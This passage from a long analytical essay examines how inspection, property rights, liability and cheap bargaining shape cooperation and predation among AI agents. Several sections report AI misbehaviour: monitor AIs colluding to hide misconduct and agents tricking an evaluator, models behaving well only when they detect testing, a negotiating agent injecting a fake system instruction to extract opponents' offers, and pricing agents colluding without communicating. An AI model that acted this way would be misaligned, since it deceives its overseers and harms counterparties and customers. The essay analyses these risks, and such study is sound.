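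For an AI agent, the fingerprint would have to cover the model's weights, its instructions, its stored memories and the software that carries out its decisions, because changing any of these could change what the agent does. The partner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that the owner, who may have the chip in their own building, hasn't extracted the key. And attestation covers only one machine, so a company could use an honest, verified agent to win a contract and a different agent to break it.

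Knowing which model is running isn't enough to predict what it will do. The programs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested averaged 76 lines, while a large language model consists of billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can link some patterns in those numbers to particular concepts, but this falls far short of guaranteeing how the model will behave. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to formally verify a general program written by an adversary. Duclaux and colleagues expect that agents will usually have to rely on a model's answers to questions, or on knowing which company made it. But Hendrycks warned that a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

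A more practical approach is to hand the decision to a short program that others can read, even if nobody can read the model that wrote it. For example, an agent might put a payment under the control of code that releases the money when the goods arrive. This guarantees only the actions that the code controls, so it can't stop the agent from misusing the customer's data.

Agents may also want to keep much of their code private, since it could contain trade secrets or reveal the lowest price they would accept. Two companies could load their agents into a sealed environment on secure hardware, where an inspection program they both trust reads everything and reports only whether each agent would keep the agreement. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a secret program has a property without revealing it, but for large models they take far more computing than running the model. Both methods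 require the companies to agree on what to check, and the check is still limited by how well the inspector understands the agent.

### Exposure, threats and collusion

Inspection can be dangerous when only one agent can inspect the other. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one agent's code shows that it will accept any offer of at least $2. If the other agent can read this code, it will offer exactly $2, when it might otherwise have offered $4 to be safe. The readable agent can't protect itself by studying its opponent, whose code is hidden. Someone with a copy of the readable agent's weights can also try millions of inputs in private until one makes it misbehave.

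Refusing to cooperate with agents that hide their code is a partial defence. A FairBot defects if it can't find a proof that the other agent will cooperate, so an unreadable agent gets 1 instead of 3 and has a reason to reveal its code. But a small business whose agent depends on one large platform may have to reveal the agent's code while the platform reveals nothing.

Even when transparency is mutual, it makes threats as credible as promises. Suppose that Eve submits a program that cooperates 40% of the time with anyone who always cooperates with her, and defects against everyone else. Frank reads it before he chooses. If he always cooperates, he averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Otherwise he gets at most 1. So he cooperates, and Eve averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. If no program bound Eve, Frank would have no reason to give in to her threat, because she would defect whatever he did.

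Tennenholtz proved that this is a general problem. Each player has a "threat point", the lowest average payoff the others can force on that player. Any set of payoffs that the players can produce by choosing their moves independently can occur in a program equilibrium, as long as everyone gets at least their threat point. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat point is 1, so the unfair split of 4.2 and 1.2 can occur, and so can mutual cooperation. New ways of hurting others would lower the threat point and make even worse bargains possible.

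Frank could have protected himself by committing first to a program that defects against anyone who offers less than full cooperation. Eve would then gain nothing from her threat. But this gives both of them a reason to commit early, before they know much about each other. If both lock in demands the other won't meet, they end up with 1 each.

Cooperation between transparent agents can also harm everyone else. Shops already make conditional commitments when they promise to match any competitor's price. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites earlier research showing that such promises can make charging the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. A seller gains no customers by cutting its price if the others will match the cut immediately. AI sellers able to read each other's pricing code could make the same commitments without advertising them.

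Duclaux and colleagues worry most about AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Two such systems face a prisoner's dilemma if each would benefit from reporting the other's misconduct but both would be better off if neither did. In that case, cooperating with each other means covering up the misconduct. The researchers cite reports from 2026 that OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others. The researchers' experiments suggest that more transparency would make such collusion easier. An AI auditor may therefore need to read the system it checks without letting that system read it.

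## Which institutions make producing pay better than taking?

Reputation and inspection both work because partners can refuse to deal with a cheat. Refusal doesn't stop a burglar, who doesn't need the victim's consent. Agents can compete productively, by making things that others will pay for, or predatorily, by taking what others have made. Law and custom have a large influence on which kind of competition prevails.

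Whether people produce wealth or take it from others may depend much less on how ambitious they are than on what their society rewards. In *Entrepreneurship*, the economist William Baumol (1990) defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious at adding to their own wealth, power and prestige, and he supposed that every society has them. Some build mills, while others turn to organised crime or to rent-seeking, which means pursuing existing wealth through lawsuits, monopolies and official favours. Baumol argued that their choice depends largely on the "rules of the game", meaning the rewards and disgrace that a society attaches to each activity. A government that wants more invention can therefore change what people gain by inventing, without having to make people more inventive, which nobody knows how to do.

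### Where ambition went

Upper-class Romans saw nothing shameful in getting rich from land, moneylending or public office, but they looked down on industry and trade and left them largely to former slaves. Public office paid very well. Cicero governed the province of Cilicia honestly and still made 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits, more than three times the yearly income he once said was enough for a life of luxury. Meanwhile, engineers at Alexandria had a working steam engine, which opened and closed a temple's doors.

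Medieval barons put their ingenuity into war, building round castle towers, for example, that had no corners for attackers to dig under. By the end of the eleventh century, towns had gained protection from arbitrary taxes and the church was trying to curb private warfare. Water mills, which the Romans had known but seldom used, became common in France and southern England. The Cistercians, an order of monks who often escaped tolls and tithes, were among the keenest builders. But they were also predatory, going to court to stop their neighbours from using animal-powered mills.

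Baumol relied on historians' work and admitted that none of it is conclusive. Much else changed between Rome and the twelfth century, and historians dispute several of the episodes. His cases make the claim plausible but don't show how large the effect is.

### Bandits who stay

A thief may have reason to protect production if he keeps taking from the same people. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares roving bandits, who plunder and move on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down as a dictator and takes a regular share as tax. When roving bandits compete, anything a villager saves may go to the next gang, so villagers stop investing and there is little left to steal. The stationary bandit collects more when his subjects prosper, so he keeps other thieves out and provides public goods that raise output.

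A ruler's restraint in seizing property depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last five years gets 40 by taxing the mill and 100 by seizing it. Taxing brings in more only if he expects to rule for more than 12.5 years.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the stationary bandit theory treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Even a ruler who does maximise revenue cares about his subjects only as taxpayers. He gains nothing by feeding people too old or ill to work, and a mindless workforce like the one in Bostrom's outsourcing story would suit him as well as a happy one.

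### A model of producing and grabbing

Economists traditionally assume that everyone's property is safe and that protecting it takes no resources. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict*, review models that drop this assumption and let people divide their resources between producing and taking from others. These models need a "contest success function", a rule that turns each side's fighting effort into a chance of winning or a share of the prize. Arming can be wasteful even if nobody fights, since people also use weapons to deter and to bargain.

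An invented example with two agents shows what secure property can and can't do. Each agent has one unit of effort. Effort spent producing yields an equal amount of output, and effort spent grabbing yields none. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own output whatever happens. The rest goes into a pool, which the two divide in proportion to their grabbing effort. If they put g₁ and g₂ into grabbing, the first agent ends up with

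s(1 − g₁) + (1 − s)(2 − g₁ − g₂) × g₁/(g₁ + g₂)

Each agent chooses its best effort given the other's. To find the equilibrium, set the derivative with respect to g₁ to zero, then set g₁ = g₂ = g because the agents are alike. This gives (1 − g)/g = (1 + s)/(1 − s), and so

g = (1 − s)/2

With no security (s = 0), half of all effort goes into grabbing. At s = 0.9, 5% does, and each agent ends up with 0.95 units, compared with 1 if neither grabbed.

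Yet grabbers still do better than agents who never grab. Let one agent put effort f into grabbing while the other puts in none. The grabber takes the whole pool and ends up with s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(2 − f). The honest agent has only s, so the grabber's lead is

2(1 − s) − f

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the grabber has 1.05 and the honest agent 0.9. If these two are the entire population, the grabber's share will grow unless it faces an expected penalty of more than 0.15.

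A smaller penalty is enough in a large population whose members pair off at random. Against an honest partner, grabbing earns 1.05 and honesty earns 1. Against a grabber, grabbing earns 0.95 and honesty earns 0.9. Grabbing gains 0.05 in both cases, so an expected penalty above 0.05 makes honesty the fitter policy.

| Secure fraction of output (s) | Effort each spends on grabbing | Income of each when both grab | Grabber's lead over an honest partner | Gain from grabbing in a large population |
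|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Security therefore shrinks the pool, so agents waste less effort fighting over it, and punishment removes the advantage that grabbers still have. Security alone would remove that advantage only if it were nearly perfect. In the two-agent case, a grabber who spends just 0.01 stays ahead until s passes 0.995.

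Penalties are harder to use because courts don't catch everyone. If they catch one grabber in five, an expected penalty of 0.15 requires a fine of 0.75. If they catch one in ten, the fine would have to be 1.5, but the grabber has only 1.05. Paying the fine to the victim halves the amount needed to close the gap between their incomes, because each payment lowers the grabber's income and raises the victim's.

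The example is hard on honest agents because it divides the pool by the ratio of the two agents' efforts, so any grabbing at all beats none. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* contrasts such rules with ones based on the difference between the efforts, under which an agent that spends nothing still gets something. If the grabber's share of the pool followed a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−10f)), it would take 62% of the pool at f = 0.05, and its lead would fall from 0.15 to about 0.003. The gain from a little aggression therefore matters a great deal, and the law alone doesn't determine it.

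Property rights can free effort in practice much as the model suggests, because a family that no longer has to guard its house can go out to work. Between 1996 and 2003, Peru's government issued titles to more than 1.2 million urban households, many of them squatters. In *Entitled to Work*, Field (2007) compared regions that the programme reached at different times, and households with stronger and weaker earlier claims. She estimated that titles substantially increased the hours people worked.

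### Engineers, lawyers and officials

Baumol's idea also predicts how people choose careers. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argued in *The Allocation of Talent* that the most able people choose work in which being slightly better than others earns them much more money. In many countries that means government or the army, because a successful official can draw on the wealth of the whole country, whereas an inventor gets part of one market for a while.

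They used the share of college students studying engineering in 1970 as a rough measure of talent going into production, and the share studying law as a rough measure of talent going into rent-seeking. They compared both shares with growth in real GDP per head from 1970 to 1985, first in 91 countries and then in the 55 with larger student populations. The table converts their results into the change in yearly growth, in percentage points, associated with an extra ten percentage points of students in each subject. Standard errors are in brackets.

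| Countries and controls | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 91 countries, income in 1960 only | +0.54 (0.27) | −0.31 (0.25) |
| 55 countries, income in 1960 only | +1.25 (0.37) | −0.65 (0.49) |
| 91 countries, further controls | −0.10 (0.23) | −0.24 (0.20) |
| 55 countries, further controls | +0.54 (0.34) | −0.78 (0.40) |

After further controls for investment, primary schooling, government spending, and revolutions and coups, neither subject has a clear effect in the full sample. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to school, and students may choose engineering because industry is already doing well. Murphy and colleagues say they don't know what ultimately causes the pattern. Law is also an imperfect measure of predation, since many lawyers enforce contracts and defend property, which would raise s in the model above.

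Later studies of students found a similar pattern. *Oil, governance and the (mis)allocation of talent in developing countries* (2015) reports that oil draws students away from engineering and towards law and business when institutions are weak. In *Institutions and the Allocation of Talent*, Alexeev, Natkhov and Polishchuk compared regions of Russia and found that science and engineering were more popular among able students where the investment climate was better.

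China's anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2013, offers a stronger test because inspectors reached some government departments and not others. In *China's Anticorruption Campaign and Civil Servant Fever*, Lai and Li (2024) compared how applications changed at inspected and uninspected departments of the central government between 2012 and 2017. This controls for lasting differences between departments and for national trends that affected them all equally. Inspected departments attracted about a third fewer applicants. Lai and Li found that the missing applicants had left the market for government jobs altogether rather than switching to other departments. Legal pay hadn't changed, but officials were more likely to be caught and spent less on receptions and trips, so some applicants had apparently wanted the job for what they could take from it.

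It is less clear that business gained what government lost. *China's Anticorruption Campaign and Entrepreneurship* (Kong and Qin, 2021) found that the campaign substantially increased entrepreneurship. But *The Economic Impact of China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Chen and Zhong, 2017) found that inspection visits reduced business entry, measured by registered capital, by 0.9%, mainly in corruption-prone sectors such as construction. Perhaps firms that would have relied on official favours did not enter while others did, though that would not fully reconcile the two results.

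The campaign also changed who wanted to work for the state. Hong (2026), in *Anti-Corruption and Selection into State Jobs*, studied applicants to 90 state organisations in two provinces. Among people who applied to the same organisation in the same year, those who had attended college in cities that inspectors had already visited scored higher on integrity and public-spiritedness and about the same on cognitive ability. Student surveys suggested that honest students had become keener on state jobs, and that the inspections hadn't made students more honest, at least in the short run. In the Price equation, this was a change in the covariance term, not the transmission term.

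The gain in honesty may still have had drawbacks. In Lai and Li's simulations, the new officials were more public-spirited but less able. *The Impact of Anticorruption Enforcement on China’s Entry-Level Civil Servants*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports that enforcement may have lowered the quality of recruits and made them less representative of society.

### Property, liability and insurance for AI agents

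All this evidence is about people, who own things, fear prison and can't copy themselves. An AI agent usually owns nothing, so a court has nothing to take from it. The court could instead make its developer or user pay.

Strict liability makes the responsible party pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, whereas ordinary negligence law requires the victim to show that somebody was careless. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability for advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because no company could pay for a catastrophe, he would let courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. The European Union has been more cautious. Its revised product liability rules cover software, and member states must apply them from December 2026, but the European Commission abandoned a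 separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Strict liability deters a large company better than a small one that can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. Compulsory insurance could help. Suppose a careless agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of $1 million, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. An insurer that can tell them apart would charge the careless agent about $10,000 a year and the careful one about $1,000, before adding its own costs. If being careful costs $5,000 a year, the careful agent is $4,000 a year cheaper to run. If the insurer can't tell them apart, both pay the same premium and the careless agent is $5,000 a year cheaper.

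The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, which should help distinguish safer agents from riskier ones. Other insurers are wary because they have few past losses from which to calculate premiums, and one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has allowed American insurers to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover.

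*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes legal duties for AI agents. In high-stakes settings such as government, developers would have to build agents that refuse illegal orders. A rule like this would help the honest firm in Hendrycks's story, whose rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, provided that inspectors can tell the two agents apart. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) suggests that societies could grant parts of legal personhood separately. For example, an AI could become a party to contracts, so that courts could sanction it, without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious.

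*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, goes further and proposes letting advanced AIs own property, make contracts and sue for harm. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which an AI with no rights may have little to lose by attacking humans, and humans who expect an attack have reason to shut it down first. If both sides can trade and keep what they earn, both have something to lose. In the model, these rights amount to a higher s for the AI, which matters only if the AI wants resources for its own purposes. Developers may prefer to prevent that.

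There are serious objections to giving AIs legal personhood and property rights. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to escape liability. A company might give a risky task to an agent with few assets and let it go bankrupt if the task causes harm. Copying makes this easier, since one copy can take the blame after passing its profits to the others. Property rights could also let AIs accumulate wealth faster than humans, until they no longer need human courts or trade with humans. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI systems both legal personhood and the right to own property.

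Making owners liable, with compulsory insurance, seems the better starting point as long as every agent has an identifiable owner with something to lose. The case for giving agents rights is stronger if some escape their owners' control, but by then it may also be harder to enforce the duties that come with those rights.

### Unmeasured work and people with nothing to trade

Even with better property law and stronger penalties, people are rewarded only for what somebody can observe. Murphy and colleagues thought this was probably the main reason so many talented Americans went into rent-seeking. A speculator or a litigator can be paid for a visible result, while an inventor in a large team often can't prove what they contributed. AI agents will face similar incentives. If a company judges its customer-service agents by how many complaints they close, an agent that spends an hour helping one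 confused customer looks worse than one that gets rid of ten. A bigger bonus for each closed complaint would favor the second agent even more.

People with nothing to trade have a more basic problem. If we add a third agent to the model that can neither produce nor grab, it gets nothing when s is 0. It still gets nothing when s is 1, because perfect property rights protect only what agents already have. Property rights can even protect cruelty. They secured Roman owners' hold on their slaves, and laws against stealing cattle do little to protect the cattle from their owners.

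Taxation could support the third agent without putting either producer at a disadvantage, as long as no rival escaped the tax. At s = 0.9, the two producers together make 1.9, so a 5% tax on their incomes would raise 0.095. But the third agent can't offer the producers anything in return, so the tax depends on enough people with power wanting it.

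## Can AI make agreements cheap enough to replace conflict?

Courts and taxes need an authority strong enough to impose them. States have no such authority above them, and powerful AI agents may not either. Both can still settle disputes by agreement, and they usually have good reason to, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why wars happen when a deal could leave both sides better off. Suppose two sides want a prize worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both of them than fighting.

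In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, then both sides prefer a deal to fighting when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is the sum of the costs, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. Fearon therefore asked what stops the two sides from finding a deal they would both prefer, since explaining why a leader might find war attractive isn't enough.

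### Why rivals miss the deal

One cause is private information. If B has secret plans that lead it to expect a 70% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 60, while A still insists on at least 50. They can't both be right about the odds. They could compare what they know, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength, so neither can take the other's word. B may also be unwilling to prove its claim by showing its plans, since A could then prepare for them.

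Fearon distinguishes bluffing from disagreements between analysts who have the same facts but can't cope with their complexity. Better AI forecasting might settle many of those disagreements, but it wouldn't reduce the motive to bluff.

The other main cause is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute land that yields 100 a year for ten years. Fighting costs each side 10, and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390, and A can expect 590. Both would do better if A promised B 40 a year, which would give B 400 and A 600. But next year A could expect 800 from fighting over the remaining nine years, and only 540 from keeping its promise. B can foresee this, and even if A gave it all of this year's yield, B could count on at most 100 more afterwards. That total of 200 is less than the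 390 it can expect from fighting now, so B attacks.

Programs that bind their owners could solve some problems of this kind, for instance by locking up money that A loses if it breaks the promise. But they can't bind a government that can switch them off. AI may also cause the sudden shifts in power that make promises worthless. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the race for advanced AI and concludes that both causes, but especially the inability to commit, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

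Fearon considered a third cause, indivisible stakes such as a throne, but found it less convincing. Rivals can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. If A and B draw lots for the throne at odds of 60 to 40, both expect more than they would from a war. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result and can still expect 30 from fighting, so it can't credibly promise beforehand to accept.

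### Assessing a secret and then forgetting it

Inventors face a milder version of the general's problem with secret plans. Investors won't pay for an idea before they see it, but once they've seen it, they no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox, after Kenneth Arrow.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes to solve this problem with AI agents. The name combines "AI" with "NDA", a non-disclosure agreement. The inventor and the investor each send an agent into a sealed environment on secure hardware. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, the investor's agent assesses it, and the two bargain over a price. If they agree, the program releases a binding agreement. If they don't, nothing about the idea leaves the hardware. Unlike a human expert, who would still remember the idea after a failed negotiation, the investor's agent can be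 deleted.

An agent might mistakenly overpay or give away too much, but in the model that Stephenson and colleagues use, a cap on the agent's budget and a minimum acceptable price preserve most of the gains. The guarantees also hold only if the hardware and the program are secure, as *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) stresses. Some inventions may be too valuable to trust fully to the hardware, but the inventor can still reveal part of the idea, which is better than revealing nothing.

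Two rival states, A and B, might use the same method. Their agents would compare military plans inside the sealed environment and report only a proposed split. But this would be much harder than selling an invention. The hardware can prove which program it ran, but not that the plans a general loaded into it were real. The proposed split would also reveal information. If it favours B more than A expected, A learns that B has a hidden advantage and can start looking for it.

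### Transaction costs and what remains without them

Most missed deals have nothing to do with war, and people miss them because finding the other party, settling terms, writing a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it take more effort than the deal is worth. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these transaction costs explain much about why firms exist and how large they are. He later argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately, without regulation.

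Suppose smoke from a factory does $5 of harm to each of 1,000 neighbours, and a filter would cost $3,000. The neighbours could buy the filter and be $2,000 better off in total. But if it costs $4 to find each neighbour, agree on a contribution and collect it, the bargaining costs $4,000 and nobody attempts it. If AI agents could do the work for a cent per neighbour, the bargaining would cost $10. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, claims that AI is already collapsing such costs.

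A neighbour can still say that the smoke doesn't bother her and let the others pay. Cheap bargaining gives her no reason to be honest about what she wants, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this does damage even when only two people are involved. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved it in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. If it is uncertain whether the buyer values the item more than the seller does, no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

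- the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more
- neither party gains by misstating its value
- neither party expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider has to contribute money.

To make honesty the best policy for both parties, a procedure has to reward each of them with the whole gain from the trade. The rewards then add up to twice the gain the trade produces.

If a buyer and a seller are each equally likely to value an item at anything from $0 to $100, the buyer values it more half the time. If they traded whenever that was true, the average gain across all cases would be $16.67. The best possible procedure without a subsidy lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. They then trade 28% of the time and gain $14.06 on average, about a sixth less than the maximum.

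Faster agents don't change this result, because the theorem already assumes that bargaining takes no effort. Inspecting an agent's code could help if it revealed the agent's true limit, for instance when a company's agent works from audited costs. But inspection can't verify how much a person minds smoke, because the agent has only its owner's word for it.

### What happened when AI agents bargained

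In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on what mattered less to them. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

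Another language model rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, so they earned more points in the settings with several issues. In the deals that were reached, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. An agent told to win by ruthless tactics did poorly because the others kept walking away. Warmth therefore raised fitness in this tournament, as long as the other side was free to leave.

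Deception also worked. An agent called Inject+Voss sent its opponents a fake system instruction that asked them to list their offers, from the opening bid to the final one, and assured them that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. It captured more value than any other agent. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the tournament, which hurt its overall ranking, but poor ratings wouldn't deter an agent that doesn't expect to meet the same partner again. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared at length before each negotiation and hid its reasoning from its opponents. It failed to reach a deal in 19% of its negotiations, and that was one of the lowest failure rates.

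*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents gained the most. They did so with aggressive proposals, even though the others frequently rejected them.

Real markets also require agents to find a partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer gained only from an order that included every requested item and amenity, and gained more if the price was lower. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when each customer's agent received the three best matches, but did worse when the agents had to search for themselves.

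Customers did even worse with longer lists of search results. With 100 results instead of three, their total gains fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, and all of them tended to accept the first proposal they received. As a result, responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Newer models may search better, but a market with this bias would select for fast businesses regardless of their quality.

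In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Forty-six percent of the employees said they would pay for such a service.

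Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

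The people with weaker agents didn't notice. They rated their deals just as fair as the others did, and of 28 people who had Haiku in one run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the goods that Haiku got them. This was a friendly market among colleagues, so it is weak evidence of how agents would treat strangers.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. A trader that reinvested all its capital at that disadvantage would fall to half its rival's size after 35 rounds. The article also gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent committed him to $900.

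### Bargaining over everything

The boldest case for such agents is Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail and negotiates with millions of other agents. If a family's child has asthma, their agent would charge a diesel truck for using their street, and the truck's agent would either pay or take another route. An ambulance or a woman in labour would pay nothing. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a joint price. For decisions about a community's character, Krier would give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth.

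Krier expects some owners to hold out for absurd sums, for example when a developer needs the consent of a whole neighbourhood. He proposes a bargaining club, in which each owner privately states the least they would accept and software turns these figures into one offer with a common price. He thinks owners would be honest because exaggerating can only prevent a deal. That isn't quite right if everyone must consent. Suppose nine owners would accept $1,000 and the tenth wants $5,000. The common price has to be at least $5,000, so the tenth owner can raise it by claiming to want $6,000. Krier's other remedy, a regular tax on whatever value owners claim, works better here because it makes exaggeration expensive.

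Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, share much of this optimism. They think cheap agents could make it practical to use market designs that economists had studied only in theory. But they don't assume that everyone would gain, even if each person had good reason to use an agent. If it takes no effort to apply for a job, every employer may receive thousands of applications. Firms may also learn to hide their true prices from agents that compare prices. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare as a question for experiments.

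Krier's system also depends on who holds which rights at the start. If residents own the air in their street, trucking firms must pay them to drive through. If the firms have the right to drive anywhere, residents must pay them to stay away. Coase argued that the parties can reach an efficient deal in both cases, but the residents are much poorer in the second. Paying for restraint also rewards threats. A firm that never meant to send trucks down the street could announce that it will, then collect money for agreeing not to.

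Ordinary extortion becomes cheaper as well. Suppose one victim in ten pays a blackmailer $1,000, an average of $100 per victim. Blackmail loses money if finding and threatening each victim costs $300 in labor, but it earns $99 per victim if an AI agent can do the same work for $1.

A price-fixing ring is also an agreement that benefits everyone who signs it. Agents that can unite 10,000 residents against a factory can unite ten landlords against their tenants even more easily. The agents may not need to communicate to do this. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple pricing programs that learned by trial and error in a simulated market came to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging any messages. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, then both returned to the higher price. Bansal and colleagues cite more recent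 experiments in which pairs of agents built on language models colluded. Competition authorities usually look for evidence that rivals communicated, and these programs leave none.

### Who enforces the deal?

Krier proposes enforcing small contracts automatically, using reputation and escrow, which holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to do. That works when a computer can check what happened, such as whether a truck entered a street. But if the parties dispute whether a builder did a good job, someone has to judge. AI is starting to lower the cost of judging too. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. It drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes final.

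An arbitrator's decision has force because a court will enforce it, and a court's because the state will. Krier acknowledges that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later, which the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the "political Coase theorem" problem. This is Fearon's commitment problem inside a state. A reader's comment at the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, raises the related objection that owners of superior agents, who will mostly be rich, could trick the payment system and bribe whoever comes to enforce the rules. Krier expects automated audits to make bribery riskier, which seems plausible as long as the people in power want the audits.

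### Peace on the stronger side's terms

Agreements that are easy to make would remove much of the waste in negative-sum competition. If A and B fight over the prize of 100, they end up with 50 and 30 on average. If they settle and split the savings equally, they get 60 and 40. But strength still determines the terms. If A buys weapons that raise its chance of winning from 60% to 70%, its share of the settlement rises from 60 to 70. So even if every dispute were settled, selection would still favour agents that are good at fighting.

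The table shows what happens when B is more humane or weaker, assuming the two sides always settle in the middle of the range.

| Situation | Possible shares for A | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins 60% of the time, and fighting costs each side 10 | 50 to 70 | 60 | 40 |
| The same, but B cares more about casualties, so fighting costs it 30 | 50 to 90 | 70 | 30 |
| B can't fight at all, and taking the prize costs A 10 | 90 to 100 | 95 | 5 |
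| B can't fight at all, and taking the prize costs A 1 | 99 to 100 | 99.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, B loses a quarter of its income because it cares about its soldiers and A knows how much it wants to avoid a war. In the last two rows, B can never get more than it would cost A to rob it. People, animals or AIs that cannot resist would gain almost nothing from better negotiators if robbing them were cheap.

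Easier bargaining also can't persuade a side that values the fight itself to settle, just as a treaty couldn't persuade Carlsmith's power-maximisers. If A valued the fight at 25, it would expect 75 from war, but B would still concede at most 70.

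## Does technology that favours defence select against aggression?

A side that can't fight back gets very little from a bargain if the other side can easily rob it. Better walls, locks or software would make robbery harder. If the stronger side had to use up resources worth 80 instead of 1 to take a prize worth 100, a settlement in the middle of the range both sides would accept would leave the weaker side with 40 instead of 0.5. If the stronger side had to use up more than 100, it would gain nothing by attacking, and the weaker side could keep the whole prize.

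Military analysts use the term "offence–defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. Technology is defence-dominant when this ratio is high, meaning that territory costs much less to hold than to take.

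### The price of being left alone

Call the ratio r, and suppose an agent owns something worth v. If the owner spends d on defence, an attacker has to spend rd to gain v. The attack stops being profitable once rd reaches v, so the owner is safe after spending

d = v/r

That is a third of the property's value when r is 3 and a tenth when r is 10. When r is 0.5, the owner would have to spend twice what the property is worth, and might as well give it up. Peaceful agents have to spend this much on defence to survive, whatever else they care about.

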